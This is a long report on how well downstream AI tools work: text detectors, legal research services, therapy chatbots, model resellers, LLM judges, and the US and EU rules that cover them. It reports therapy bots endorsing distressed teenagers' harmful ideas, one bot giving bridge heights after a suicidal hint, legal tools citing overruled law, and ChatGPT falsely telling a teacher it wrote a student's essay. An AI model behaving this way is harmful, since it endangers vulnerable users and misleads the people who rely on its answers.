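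That calculation assumes honest people still write as they did before ChatGPT. They may not, since many now read a lot of AI-written text and use software that suggests phrases. Researchers rely on old writing because its date proves no chatbot wrote it, so they can't easily measure false positives on what people write today.

#### Reading the score correctly

Jabarian and Imas's main results are less useful to a buyer than their figures for a fixed cut-off. The main results use a separate cut-off for each detector and type of text, chosen to best separate the test passages. Originality.ai's cut-off was 0.72 for résumés but 0.003 for novels, so a chapter of a novel that scored 0.01 would count as AI-written, which few customers would guess. With these cut-offs, Originality.ai missed at most 4.4% of Claude Opus 4's passages in any category, compared with 37% overall at a fixed cut-off of 0.5.

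GPTZero replied that the researchers had read the wrong field in its output. This is plausible, because in the original audit its false-positive rate was identical at every cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9, which is odd for a score that is supposed to be a probability. GPTZero also reran the test itself and reported better accuracy than Pangram or Originality.ai, with false-positive rates of about 0.1%, but it has a commercial interest in that result.

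A similar mistake could explain why two studies disagree about an older detector, which OpenAI released in 2019 to recognize text from GPT-2. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports that it flagged 1.7% of about 60,000 Reddit posts. In Jabarian and Imas's audit, what seems to be the same detector or a close relative flagged 95% of human passages at the same cut-off. Different kinds of text could account for some of the gap. Someone may also have mistaken the probability of "human" for the probability of "AI", an error that customers could make too.

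### Differences between groups of writers

Isley and colleagues found no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or people who had taken an English test, more often than others. This is good news about the problem from 2023, but only around 30 applicants in the early years had a false flag of the strict kind, which is too few to rule out a modest difference. Applicants to a competitive master's program also probably write better English than the average language student.

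Some other detectors still perform badly on second-language writers. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available research detectors, at their default settings, on manuscripts by non-native English speakers. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, a detector called Binoculars flagged almost none as AI-written, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, and four simple detectors based on word probabilities flagged nearly all.

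Human editors had then corrected each manuscript's English, so Park and colleagues could compare the original and edited versions. The editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate from 25% to 32% but lowered the rate for another detector, MAGE, from 17% to 8%. (Another table in the paper gives a larger drop for MAGE over the same years.) Writing more polished English therefore doesn't reliably protect an author, because it can raise or lower the false-positive rate depending on the detector.

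The study shows high error rates for these writers, but it had no native speakers for comparison, so it doesn't show a bias against them. One of its authors works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. None of the 13 detectors was a current commercial product, but free tools often use research detectors, as Workado's did.

Chambers and Kelley looked for bias against autistic writers, who have reported many false accusations. The old GPT-2 detector flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from similar general forums. When the researchers cut every post to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the researchers had to infer who was autistic from where people posted. The study would be worth repeating with a detector that schools use.

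### AI text that detectors miss

A low false-positive rate alone isn't impressive, because detector makers set their products to avoid false accusations. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* makes this point about a test that used only human texts. Pangram and Originality.ai classified the texts correctly, while some other detectors got every one wrong.

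In Epoch AI's test, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the passages a model wrote after seeing five samples of an author's work. They missed scientific writing most often, at 24% to 29%. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages in which Gemini imitated an author. A student could do roughly what Epoch AI did by uploading a few old essays and asking for another in the same style.

"Humanizers", which rewrite AI text to disguise it, worked against some detectors but not others in 2025. Jabarian and Imas ran every AI passage through a humanizer called StealthGPT. GPTZero then missed about half or more of the passages in most categories, and Originality.ai missed up to 21%. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages. These figures are more than a year old, and the detectors and humanizers have probably changed since.

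Indicator reports that Pangram advertises 99.98% accuracy. In Epoch AI's tests, Pangram made no errors on 792 passages of human text and plain AI text. This is compatible with the advertised figure, but confirming it would take about 15,000 passages without an error. Accuracy falls to 97% when the style-imitating passages are included, and it would have fallen further if Epoch AI had used more of them.

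### One student's case

Washington State University's detector checked almost 150,000 assignments in one term, according to a memo described in Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026). The university assumed a 1% false-positive rate and estimated that nearly 1,500 flags were false. It didn't base this estimate on an investigation of the flags, so the true number could be much lower or higher.

Turnitin's detector labeled an essay by Orion Newby, a student at Adelphi University in New York, 100% AI-generated, and the university found Newby guilty of misconduct. Newby went to court, and in January 2026 a New York court overturned the finding. It held that the university had relied too heavily on Turnitin and hadn't given Newby the appeal that its own procedures promised, according to DoNews' *美学生因AI检测误判胜诉，高校反思工具可靠性* (2026), a short, machine-written news item.

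Newby had submitted results from several other detectors, all showing 0% AI. This is decent evidence that Turnitin was wrong, but not proof, because detectors often miss AI text. The court's reported reasons concern the university's evidence and procedure. Neither side could produce a reference standard for a single essay, so a university needs evidence besides the score, such as drafts or a conversation with the student.

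### Legal research services

Wrappers are harder to audit than detectors because someone has to grade their open-ended answers. The most careful audit of wrappers so far is of legal research services, which search a database of real legal documents and give the results to a language model that writes an answer with links. Courts had already punished lawyers for filing briefs that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI.

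Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested this in *Hallucination-Free?*, first released in 2024. They wrote 202 questions. Some were ordinary research questions, and others were deliberately difficult, such as those that rested on a false premise. Legal experts graded each answer by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source for a claim the source didn't support.

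| | Accurate | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% |
| GPT-4 without a legal database | 49% | 43% |

The remaining answers were incomplete, usually because the service declined to answer. With 202 questions, the margin of error is about 5 to 7 percentage points. A third service, Ask Practical Law AI, also hallucinated in at least 17% of its answers and left most questions unanswered.

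Searching a database helped, since both Lexis+ AI and Westlaw hallucinated less than GPT-4 did. The errors that remained were harder to notice. In one answer about abortion law, Lexis+ AI stated the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Because *Casey* is a real case, a lawyer who checked only that the citation existed would have missed the error.

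LexisNexis defended its advertising by saying that it promised real linked citations rather than perfect answers. Many buyers would have understood "hallucination-free" more broadly. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and Practical Law, objected that the first version of the study had tested Practical Law's tool on questions it wasn't meant for. The researchers had asked for access to Westlaw's tool but hadn't received it. Thomson Reuters then provided access, and Westlaw's tool hallucinated about twice as often as Practical Law's.

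Thomson Reuters also said that its internal tests found Westlaw's tool about 90% accurate on the kinds of questions customers ask. Both figures could be right, because Magesh and colleagues chose many questions to expose weaknesses. But outsiders could read the questions and grading rules for the Stanford study, not those for the company's tests.

Later results suggest that the underlying models have caught up with the specialist products. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, compared three legal research products with ChatGPT and with lawyers on about 200 questions. The AI systems scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialist products, but they were better at citing authoritative sources. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters didn't take part, so the results provide little evidence about whether the two best-known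 services have improved. All the models involved are now more than a year old.

### Therapy chatbots

In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025), Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist in Boston, tested ten chatbots that teenagers might use for emotional support, including companion and therapy bots. Clark posed as three troubled teenagers, each of whom suggested two bad ideas to each bot. The bots actively endorsed the idea in 19 of 60 cases (32%). No bot opposed all six ideas, and four endorsed at least half.

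The bots' support varied widely by idea, which the total doesn't show. Nine of the ten bots supported a depressed girl's wish to stay in her room for a month, but all ten opposed a teenager's wish to try cocaine. The bots seemed to detect well-known dangers better than those that take some clinical judgment to recognize. Safety scorers likewise agree more about violence than about advice.

Also in 2025, Jared Moore and colleagues found that commercial therapy bots could miss an obvious hint of suicidal intent. They told Noni, a bot on the counseling platform 7 Cups, that they had just lost their job and asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 meters. Noni expressed sympathy and gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge's towers.

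Both studies are small, and neither can show whether a wrapper's instructions or the underlying model caused the fault. To find out, researchers would have to send the same messages directly to the model, as Magesh and colleagues did with GPT-4. The risk to users is the same either way, but the bot's developer needs to know which part to fix.

### Services that supply a different model

Some companies resell access to models, and their customers can't see which model is answering. A reseller could save money by substituting a cheaper model, or by compressing the original so that it needs less memory.

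Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a statistical check for this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The auditor sends the same prompts to the reseller and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers from each, and measures how similar the answers are:

difference = average similarity within the reseller's answers + average similarity within the trusted answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

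If both sets come from the same model, answers should be about as similar between the sets as within them, and the result should be close to zero. The auditor then compares the result with the differences expected by chance. With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected a change in the model 77% of the time.

The researchers used the test on 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models, and 11 of them gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's released version. Compression, a software bug or a different setting could cause such a difference, so the result doesn't show that the companies were cheating. But a customer who chose one of those 11 services because of Llama's published safety scores was relying on tests of a somewhat different system.

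Outright substitution of one model for another seems common among unofficial resellers, which sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini to people who can't easily buy it from the developer. *Real Money, Fake Models*, an audit from 2026, found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and tested three of them in depth. Their performance differed from the official service's by up to 47 percentage points, and about 46% of the model identity checks failed. Some of the research that relied on these services is therefore probably about the wrong model.

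### Why there is no error rate for the whole market

These results measure different things, so averaging them or combining them into a statement such as "a third of AI products fail" would be meaningless. Magesh and colleagues counted wrong answers to hard questions, Clark counted endorsements of bad ideas, and Gao and colleagues counted services whose output differed from a reference.

The products examined are also not a random sample. The FTC opens a case when it suspects deception, so its cases can't be used to estimate how common deception is. Researchers mostly test well-known products, which may be better than obscure ones, and companies that expect a bad result can refuse to take part. Nobody has a complete list of the wrappers and detectors on sale, and estimating the risk to users would also require weighting each product by its number of users, so that an app with ten users didn't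 count as much as Turnitin.

Grading a random sample of products in the same way could give a useful estimate for a narrower group, such as the 500 most downloaded health chatbots. Even then, if 10 of 50 products failed, the group's true failure rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. The estimate would also go out of date quickly, because a company can replace the model behind its product without telling anyone.

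## What people do with a tool's result

A false result does harm only if somebody relies on it. A teacher who talks to the student about a wrongly flagged essay and then drops the matter loses an hour, but a teacher who gives the essay a zero punishes the student for something they didn't do. Surveys show how many people say they use these tools. Experiments show how people react when a researcher changes what is on the screen, usually with little at stake. Records of actual decisions cover cases with real consequences, but often nobody knows which results were wrong.

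### Who uses the tools, and who tests them

*Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, found that 43% of US teachers in grades 6 to 12 regularly used AI-text detectors and another 27% had tried them. The survey covered 806 teachers between June and August 2025, according to K-12 Dive. Only 18% said their training had covered how to detect AI-written work, and 15% said it had covered how to respond when they suspected AI use. Even if every teacher trained in detection was a regular user, more than half of the regular users had no such training.

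These figures measure use, not trust, since a teacher can run every essay through a detector and still ignore most of the scores.

Researchers who use LLM judges are better placed to validate them than a teacher is to validate a detector, but most don't report doing so. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) examined papers on text generation from four major conferences. Of the 679 papers that used an LLM judge, 254 (37%) compared it with human judgments. (The abstract's figure of "fewer than 8%" is a share of all 3,334 papers in the sample, most of which used no judge.) Another 179 papers had ratings from both people and a judge but reported no comparison. In 76% of those, the people and the judge had rated at least one of the same qualities, so the researchers could probably have compared them using data they already had. Some of the remaining papers may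 have relied on validation by others.

Medical researchers don't seem to be much more careful. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* covers 49 studies. Thirteen involved no human evaluators, and the other 36 had a median of three. None of the 49 tested whether the LLM judge's verdicts stayed stable over time.

Companies that run AI agents seem to rely on people more. In the survey for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74% had people check the outputs, 52% used an LLM judge, and 39% reported combining the two. Every case-study team that used a judge also had human reviewers. The judges scored confidence in each response, and experts reviewed the low-confidence ones plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample can reveal errors in responses that the judge scored as high-confidence. But companies that agree to be studied may be more careful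 than average, and reviewing outputs does not by itself measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, reports that participants said developers who install safety filters often can't tell why a filter blocks a particular input or output. The participants wanted to be able to adjust thresholds and set exceptions.

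### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help

In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists often overtrusted and misused interpretability tools, and that few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Those tools explained much simpler models than today's. Later experiments have mostly tested people who receive an AI system's answer to a question, so their results apply to dashboards and safety scores only by analogy.

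In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants made a decision alone, then saw an AI prediction, then an explanation of it. Their average confidence was 3.66 at the start, 3.61 after the prediction and 3.81 after the explanation. Their accuracy with the explanation was 48.8%, no better than with the prediction alone. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), Mark Steyvers and colleagues also found, with 301 participants, that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

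One possible reason is that people don't evaluate the content. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critical review, cites a study in which people took an AI to be competent just because it gave an explanation. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the AI sometimes gave a flawed explanation for a correct decision. Most participants tried to make sense of the explanation rather than doubt the decision. If people treat feature labels the same way, a user who sees a wrong label on a dashboard may invent a reason why it fits.

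Explanations work better when they give people something to check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged whether AI-generated answers about a document were correct. Some had only the full document, some also had passages a search tool had retrieved from it, and others had an explanation written by a language model. Both the passages and the explanations made people faster, but the explanations also made them rely more on the AI's answers and become worse at spotting wrong ones. The retrieved passages were a good compromise for simple questions, but people may do best with the whole document for complex ones. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI partners, similarly found that explanations citing specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%.

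A teacher who uses an AI-text detector usually has nothing in the essay to check the verdict against. *NotAI.AI* (2026) presents a detector that explains its verdicts using measured features of the text. Two language models judged over 94% of the explanations faithful to the detector's evidence, though one of these judges came from the same family as the model that wrote the explanations. The paper states that this test measures fidelity to the evidence, not whether the verdict is right. A teacher could therefore get an accurate explanation of how the detector wrongly flagged an essay as AI-written, and might trust the verdict more because of it.

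### Whether experience helps

People don't always over-trust AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants whose first choice was wrong rejected the AI's correct suggestion about half the time. Those with experience of AI switched to the correct answer 47.1% of the time, and those without such experience 51.0%.

Text explanations worked best for the experienced participants, who distinguished good advice from bad to some extent. They switched answers 51.1% of the time when the AI was right, but also gave up a correct answer 36.9% of the time when the AI wrongly disagreed.

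People who are confident in their initial judgment are also less likely to adopt a conflicting AI recommendation, which improves decisions only if their confidence is justified. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance*, each extra point of initial confidence cut the odds of adopting such a recommendation by about 42%. For someone who would adopt one half the time, one more point of confidence would reduce that to about 37%.

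Knowing the subject may help more than knowing about AI in general. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that such people are accurate at recognizing AI-written articles, so they could plausibly check the essays a detector flags. The researchers paid an average of $2.82 per article, and at that rate checking 100 essays would cost about $282. A school could probably afford that, but it would first need to confirm that its readers can still recognize text from current models. The readers would also need to judge each essay before seeing the detector's score, because otherwise they might simply agree with it.

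### Warnings, displayed uncertainty and forced checks

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) suggests that displaying a tool's uncertainty reduces excessive trust only slightly. In its experiment, about 200 people rated their confidence in their own decisions from 1 to 7. They averaged about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Compared with explaining the verdict or giving no explanation, explaining the uncertainty made no detectable difference to their confidence or to how much they said they relied on the AI. They were only about 0.14 points less confident when the AI's advice was wrong, so they had little sense of when it was failing.

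*AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2020 study in which showing an AI's confidence score improved medical diagnoses. In the paper's own experiment, however, confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched answers. Any benefit also depends on the scores being well calibrated, and activation oracles' ratings of their own confidence are not.

AI-text detectors already come with written warnings. Turnitin tells universities not to penalize a student on its score alone, and says in *What should I do if the AI Writing score is high* that the final decision rests with the instructor. But Moorhouse and Jia (2026) report in *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* that many institutions treat the scores as evidence in misconduct cases. Some are also setting thresholds above which a student may face discipline, which makes much of the instructor's decision depend on the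 score.

People may rely on a tool's result even when their employer has told them not to. NPR's *Teachers Are Using Software To See If Students Used AI* (2025) describes a teacher in Prince George's County, Maryland, who ran a detector on the work of a student named Ostovitz. The school district said that it doesn't pay for the software and that it advises staff during training not to rely on such tools. After a meeting about the matter, the teacher reportedly no longer believed that Ostovitz had used AI.

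None of this measures how much a warning changes behavior, because nobody knows what the same people would have done without it. A university could find out by showing the warning to a random half of its instructors, but no one seems to have published such a trial. Turnitin's decision to replace low scores with an asterisk is probably more effective than any warning, since instructors can't over-interpret a score they don't see. Turnitin's reason, as quoted by Mount Royal University, is that false positives are more common in that range.

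There is a little evidence on the effect of warning people that a detector will examine their work. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), all the writers had the same chatbot, but the researchers told only some of them that detection software would check their text. The warning only slightly changed how they wrote.

Making people think before they accept an answer has better support. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which "cognitive forcing", or requiring people to engage with an explanation before deciding, reduced over-reliance. But people may dislike what helps them. According to *Beyond Explainable AI*, participants in one study handled wrong AI predictions best under the conditions that they "preferred and trusted the least". A vendor that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction would probably remove the requirement to engage with an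 explanation first.

### What happens to real flags

Experiments with volunteers might overstate how readily people act on a result, because accusing a real student is unpleasant and takes work. The Cheat Sheet's newsletter article *New Research* describes a university experiment in which graders knew that some papers were AI-written and were told to report any they suspected through the normal misconduct process. They formally reported only 55% of the AI papers, even though these had been flagged.

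The Cheat Sheet, which is favorable to detectors, argues that this undercuts the idea that false positives ruin students' lives. A flag is indeed not a conviction, especially at this university, where several panels review a case before any penalty. But if graders can't tell true flags from false ones, they will report 55% of the false ones too. Whether an innocent student faces those panels would then depend on who graded the paper.

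It is also unclear whether the graders held back because they distrusted the detector. Some may have wanted to avoid the paperwork or preferred to speak to the student privately, and those reasons would not show whether they trusted it.

In *Communication Strategies in AI-Related Plagiarism Cases*, Ziyanak and Abrams studied 149 cases that three instructors had identified in classes with 901 enrolled students. They recommend using Turnitin flexibly, alongside conversations with students. Because the sample includes only identified cases, it can show how instructors handle a suspicion, but not how many flags they ignored or cases they missed.

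Some people trust these tools because they misunderstand what the tools can do. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, quotes a student whose teacher asked ChatGPT whether it had written the student's essay. ChatGPT answered yes, but the answer was worthless as evidence because ChatGPT has no general record of what it has written for other people. The student then had to explain to several teachers and school board members how AI and detectors work. Nobody has verified the student's story, and people with a grievance are more likely to post.

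The same study found that students discussed detectors much more than teachers did, and that some students worried about them without having been accused. Ostovitz now runs every homework assignment through several detectors before handing it in. Moorhouse and Jia describe a black market that sells such checks to anxious students. Even students who doubt that the detectors are accurate may feel they have to run these checks, because their teachers might trust the results.

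### Lessons from informed consent

*Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, a 2024 position paper by Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues, argues that AI developers and regulators can learn from doctors, who have long had to explain technical and uncertain matters to lay people. It draws particularly on informed consent. Before a treatment, a doctor should describe its risks, benefits and alternatives in simple language, and the patient can ask questions or refuse.

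Menon and colleagues argue that an explanation should have a stated purpose and suit its audience, with more detail where the risk is higher. For a detector, this might mean telling the teacher how many flags are false in classes like theirs, and telling the student how to contest one. Developers should also offer explanations routinely. Patients tend to ask about false positives when a mammogram finds something, but they may ask nothing when it doesn't. A company may be similarly tempted to ask nothing when its chatbot passes a safety scorer, even though a pass can be as wrong as a flag.

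They also warn against giving too much detail, and cite research in which people with and without technical expertise in AI trusted numbers they couldn't interpret. A dashboard full of feature activations could impress an engineer as well as a layperson.

Their most debatable lesson is that explanations have value in themselves, because they respect people's dignity and autonomy. The experiments above show that an explanation can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. Both points can be right. A university owes an accused student an explanation of the score but shouldn't treat the explanation as further evidence of guilt.

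The comparison has limits, some of which Menon and colleagues acknowledge. Doctors can notice that a patient is confused and are professionally expected to respond, but a website can't notice confusion, and software developers have no equivalent professional discipline. Consent can also become a formality. Everyone on the research team had signed a long form at the dentist without reading it. The researchers therefore suggest that regulators ask for evidence that users understand an explanation. Patients are also supposed to understand what they consent to, but enforcement is largely informal.

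Nobody seems to have tested whether consent-style communication helps lay users judge an AI tool's result. The five lessons come from the researchers' discussions and their reading of laws, guidelines and history. The closest experiment they cite, by Nadia Nahar and colleagues in 2024, studied policies on explanations rather than users' judgment. It found that developers could easily satisfy the letter of a policy with poor explanations.

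### Tools without user studies

The tools that are hardest for users to check also have the least evidence about how people use them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and assesses the evidence that features are meaningful, reflect the model's workings and can be used to change its behavior. Such evidence doesn't show whether a compliance officer makes better decisions after reading a feature's label, and there seem to be no published user studies of feature labels.

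The same appears to be true of activation verbalizers, since the investigators in Anthropic's auditing test were AI agents, not people. There also seem to be no published experiments on whether safety grades or application trust scores lead buyers to choose safer products, or on what people do after a guard classifier blocks a request.

Such experiments wouldn't be hard to design. *ExaGPT* (2025) presents an AI-text detector that shows similar passages as evidence, and reports a test in which people used that evidence to judge whether the detector's verdict was correct. Researchers could run a similar test on a dashboard by giving some users deliberately wrong labels and counting how many notice.

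## Which laws and standards cover these tools now

In the US and the EU, companies can sell most downstream AI tools without showing that they work. Neither seems to have a law specifically for such tools. More general laws apply to some of them, depending on what the vendor claims and how the customer uses the tool.

### US consumer protection law

A business that makes an objective claim about its product needs evidence before it publishes the claim. The FTC explained this duty, called substantiation, in a policy statement attached to a 1984 decision, and the Workado order applies the same rule. A company that advertises without a "reasonable basis" breaks the law even if later tests show that the claim was true. The FTC often considers a lawsuit inappropriate in that situation, but it won't delay one to let a company collect evidence.

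The amount of evidence a company needs depends on its claim. A company that says "tests prove" something must have tests that prove it. If the company mentions no particular kind of evidence, the FTC considers the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts would think reasonable. Testing a detector is fairly cheap and a false accusation can be serious, so a detector vendor would presumably need a decent test on the kind of writing its customers submit.

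The duty also covers implied claims, if the customer's interpretation is reasonable. A vendor whose dashboard puts a green "safe" badge next to a model might therefore need evidence, even if the dashboard never mentions accuracy.

But a vendor only has to substantiate the claims it makes, so one that is worried about the FTC can delete its accuracy figure instead of testing its product. Its customers will then know even less than before. The policy statement doesn't exempt free tools, and people could use Workado's detector for free, but many free tools have no advertising for the FTC to challenge. The FTC's authority also mostly covers businesses run for profit, so it may not extend to a nonprofit's website.

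The duty protects people who rely on the advertising. A student wrongly accused because of a detector's result usually didn't buy the detector and may never have seen the accuracy claim.

EPIC (2025), a privacy group, asked the FTC to call Workado's conduct unfair as well as deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. In principle, the FTC could use this test against a vendor that made no claims. But EPIC argued that customers couldn't avoid the harm because Workado had deceived them, so its argument would be weaker against such a vendor.

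The FTC checks claims only after companies make them, usually through private requests to individual companies. It used to send similar requests to whole industries, but stopped because this was costly and achieved little. Approval from an industry's own standards group doesn't protect a company from prosecution. A company that breaks an order like Workado's can face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025).

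States can act too. FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions* notes that every state has consumer protection laws covering ads that run there. EPIC cites a case that California's attorney general and the FTC jointly brought against CRI Genetics, a DNA testing company, over false claims about its algorithm's accuracy. Some states have also passed laws about particular uses of AI. In August 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering AI therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it, but the law doesn't set an accuracy test for chatbots.

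### US rules for medical software

Software is a medical device in the US if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current view of which products qualify. There are four criteria, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and the CITI Program both discuss:

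1. The software doesn't analyze medical images or signals.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient data and trusted clinical references.
3. It supports a clinician's decision instead of making it.
4. The clinician can understand the reasons for its recommendation and review them independently.

The fourth criterion relies on the clinician to catch the software's mistakes. That is risky for a wrapper around a language model, because the model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. Several experiments have also found that explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

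In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its position on clinical decision support software that gives only one recommendation. It had been reluctant to exclude such software from the device rules, but now it won't enforce them where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other criteria, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the FDA made the changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner presented the changes as a way to promote innovation in AI, but the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI.

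The next day, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports. The guidance described three kinds of evidence: that the software's output is related to the medical condition, that the software processes its data correctly, and that the results are accurate in the patients it is meant for. Geneticists make a similar distinction between analytic and clinical validity. The legal requirements for devices remain, but manufacturers have lost a useful explanation of how to meet them.

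The exclusion doesn't cover software for patients. The CITI Program describes decision support for patients and caregivers as "generally device territory". A company may still avoid the device rules by selling its app as a general wellness product. The FDA updated its guidance on those products at the same time, and Jones Day's *A Relaxing 2026* says the guidance covers software that isn't a device and low-risk devices that the FDA chooses not to regulate. Two apps could therefore use the same model and give nearly the same answers, but only the one marketed to treat an anxiety disorder, rather than to help with everyday stress, would clearly be a device.

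If an app counts as a medical device, the evidence it needs depends on its risk. The FDA reviews many devices before they go on sale, but often not the lowest-risk ones.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers more of these tools than either American regime. It defines a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A company that builds a wrapper is therefore the provider of its application, even though another company trained the model. Companies that sell detectors or safety scorers are also providers. A "deployer" is an organization that uses such a system in its work.

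Most of the EU AI Act's demanding rules apply only to high-risk systems. These are AI systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as scoring exams or sorting job applications, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The provider must test the system, document the results, and state its accuracy in the instructions. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum.

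A customer can also become a provider. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) lists three ways: putting its own brand on somebody else's high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or adapting an ordinary system for a high-risk use. A school that set up a general chatbot to grade exams would be an example of the third.

The original provider then has to help the new one. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, this includes sharing documentation, describing known limitations and failures, and giving technical access for testing. Companies that build on other people's models badly need this information. But the original provider doesn't have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that its system isn't to be turned into a high-risk one. It could do that with a sentence in its terms of use.

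Suppliers of tools and components for high-risk systems have a similar duty to agree in writing what information and access the system's provider will get. This could make the vendor of a guard classifier reveal error rates that it would otherwise keep private. Suppliers that release their tools publicly under a free and open-source license are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The amendments also added fines for breaking either duty.

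#### Who checks, and from when

For most uses on the list, the provider checks its own system. According to the amending regulation, biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are currently the only listed systems that can require an outside assessment body. National authorities can demand the documentation and investigate afterwards. The EU's AI Office supervises a system if the same company or corporate group made both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. National authorities generally supervise systems built on an unrelated company's model, unless those systems are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

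The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that make nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses on the Act's list |
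| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* confirms that the postponement didn't affect the duty to tell people they are talking to AI. A wrapper company can meet that duty even if its tool gives bad answers.

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start will be exempt until their design changes significantly. A vendor could therefore release an untested product in November 2027 and keep selling it. Detector vendors might lose the exemption because they have to keep updating their products to recognize new models, but it is unclear how much retraining counts as a significant change. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

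### Standards and testing guidance

None of the main technical standards is compulsory in itself. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, advises organizations to show that a system is valid and reliable, and to document how far the results apply beyond the conditions in which they developed it. This is good advice for every tool discussed here, but NIST doesn't set a pass mark or check whether anyone follows it.

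ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, publish a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001. Companies can pay an outside auditor to certify that they meet it. The certificate covers how a company manages its AI systems, so a company with well-run procedures and an inaccurate detector could get one. ISO/IEC TS 4213 is more relevant to detectors and guards because it describes how to measure a classifier's performance, though it doesn't set a minimum level.

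European standards will matter more because the authorities presume that a company following a "harmonised" standard complies with the matching part of the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of these standards, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. A detector vendor preparing for December 2027 therefore has no harmonised standard for testing accuracy.

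### Four tools under these rules

The table applies the rules to four typical tools. "Evidence" means evidence that the tool works for its stated use.

| Tool | Does the law cover it? | Is evidence required? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-text detector in a school | US: consumer protection law. EU: AI Act, but probably not as high-risk when used on homework | US: for advertised claims. EU: not now; from December 2027 if the use is high-risk | US: FTC or a state, afterwards. EU: the vendor, then national authorities |
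| Guard classifier bought by a company | US: consumer protection law. EU: AI Act, usually not as high-risk | US: for advertised claims. EU: usually only indirectly, through the system it protects | Mostly the buyer |
| Free feature dashboard for researchers | Mostly not, in either place | No | Its users |
| Health app built on a general model | US: device rules or consumer protection law. EU: medical device law if it is a device, plus the AI Act | US: depends on the risk, or only for advertised claims if it is a wellness app. EU: yes, if it is a device | US: FDA or FTC. EU: often an outside body, if it is a device |

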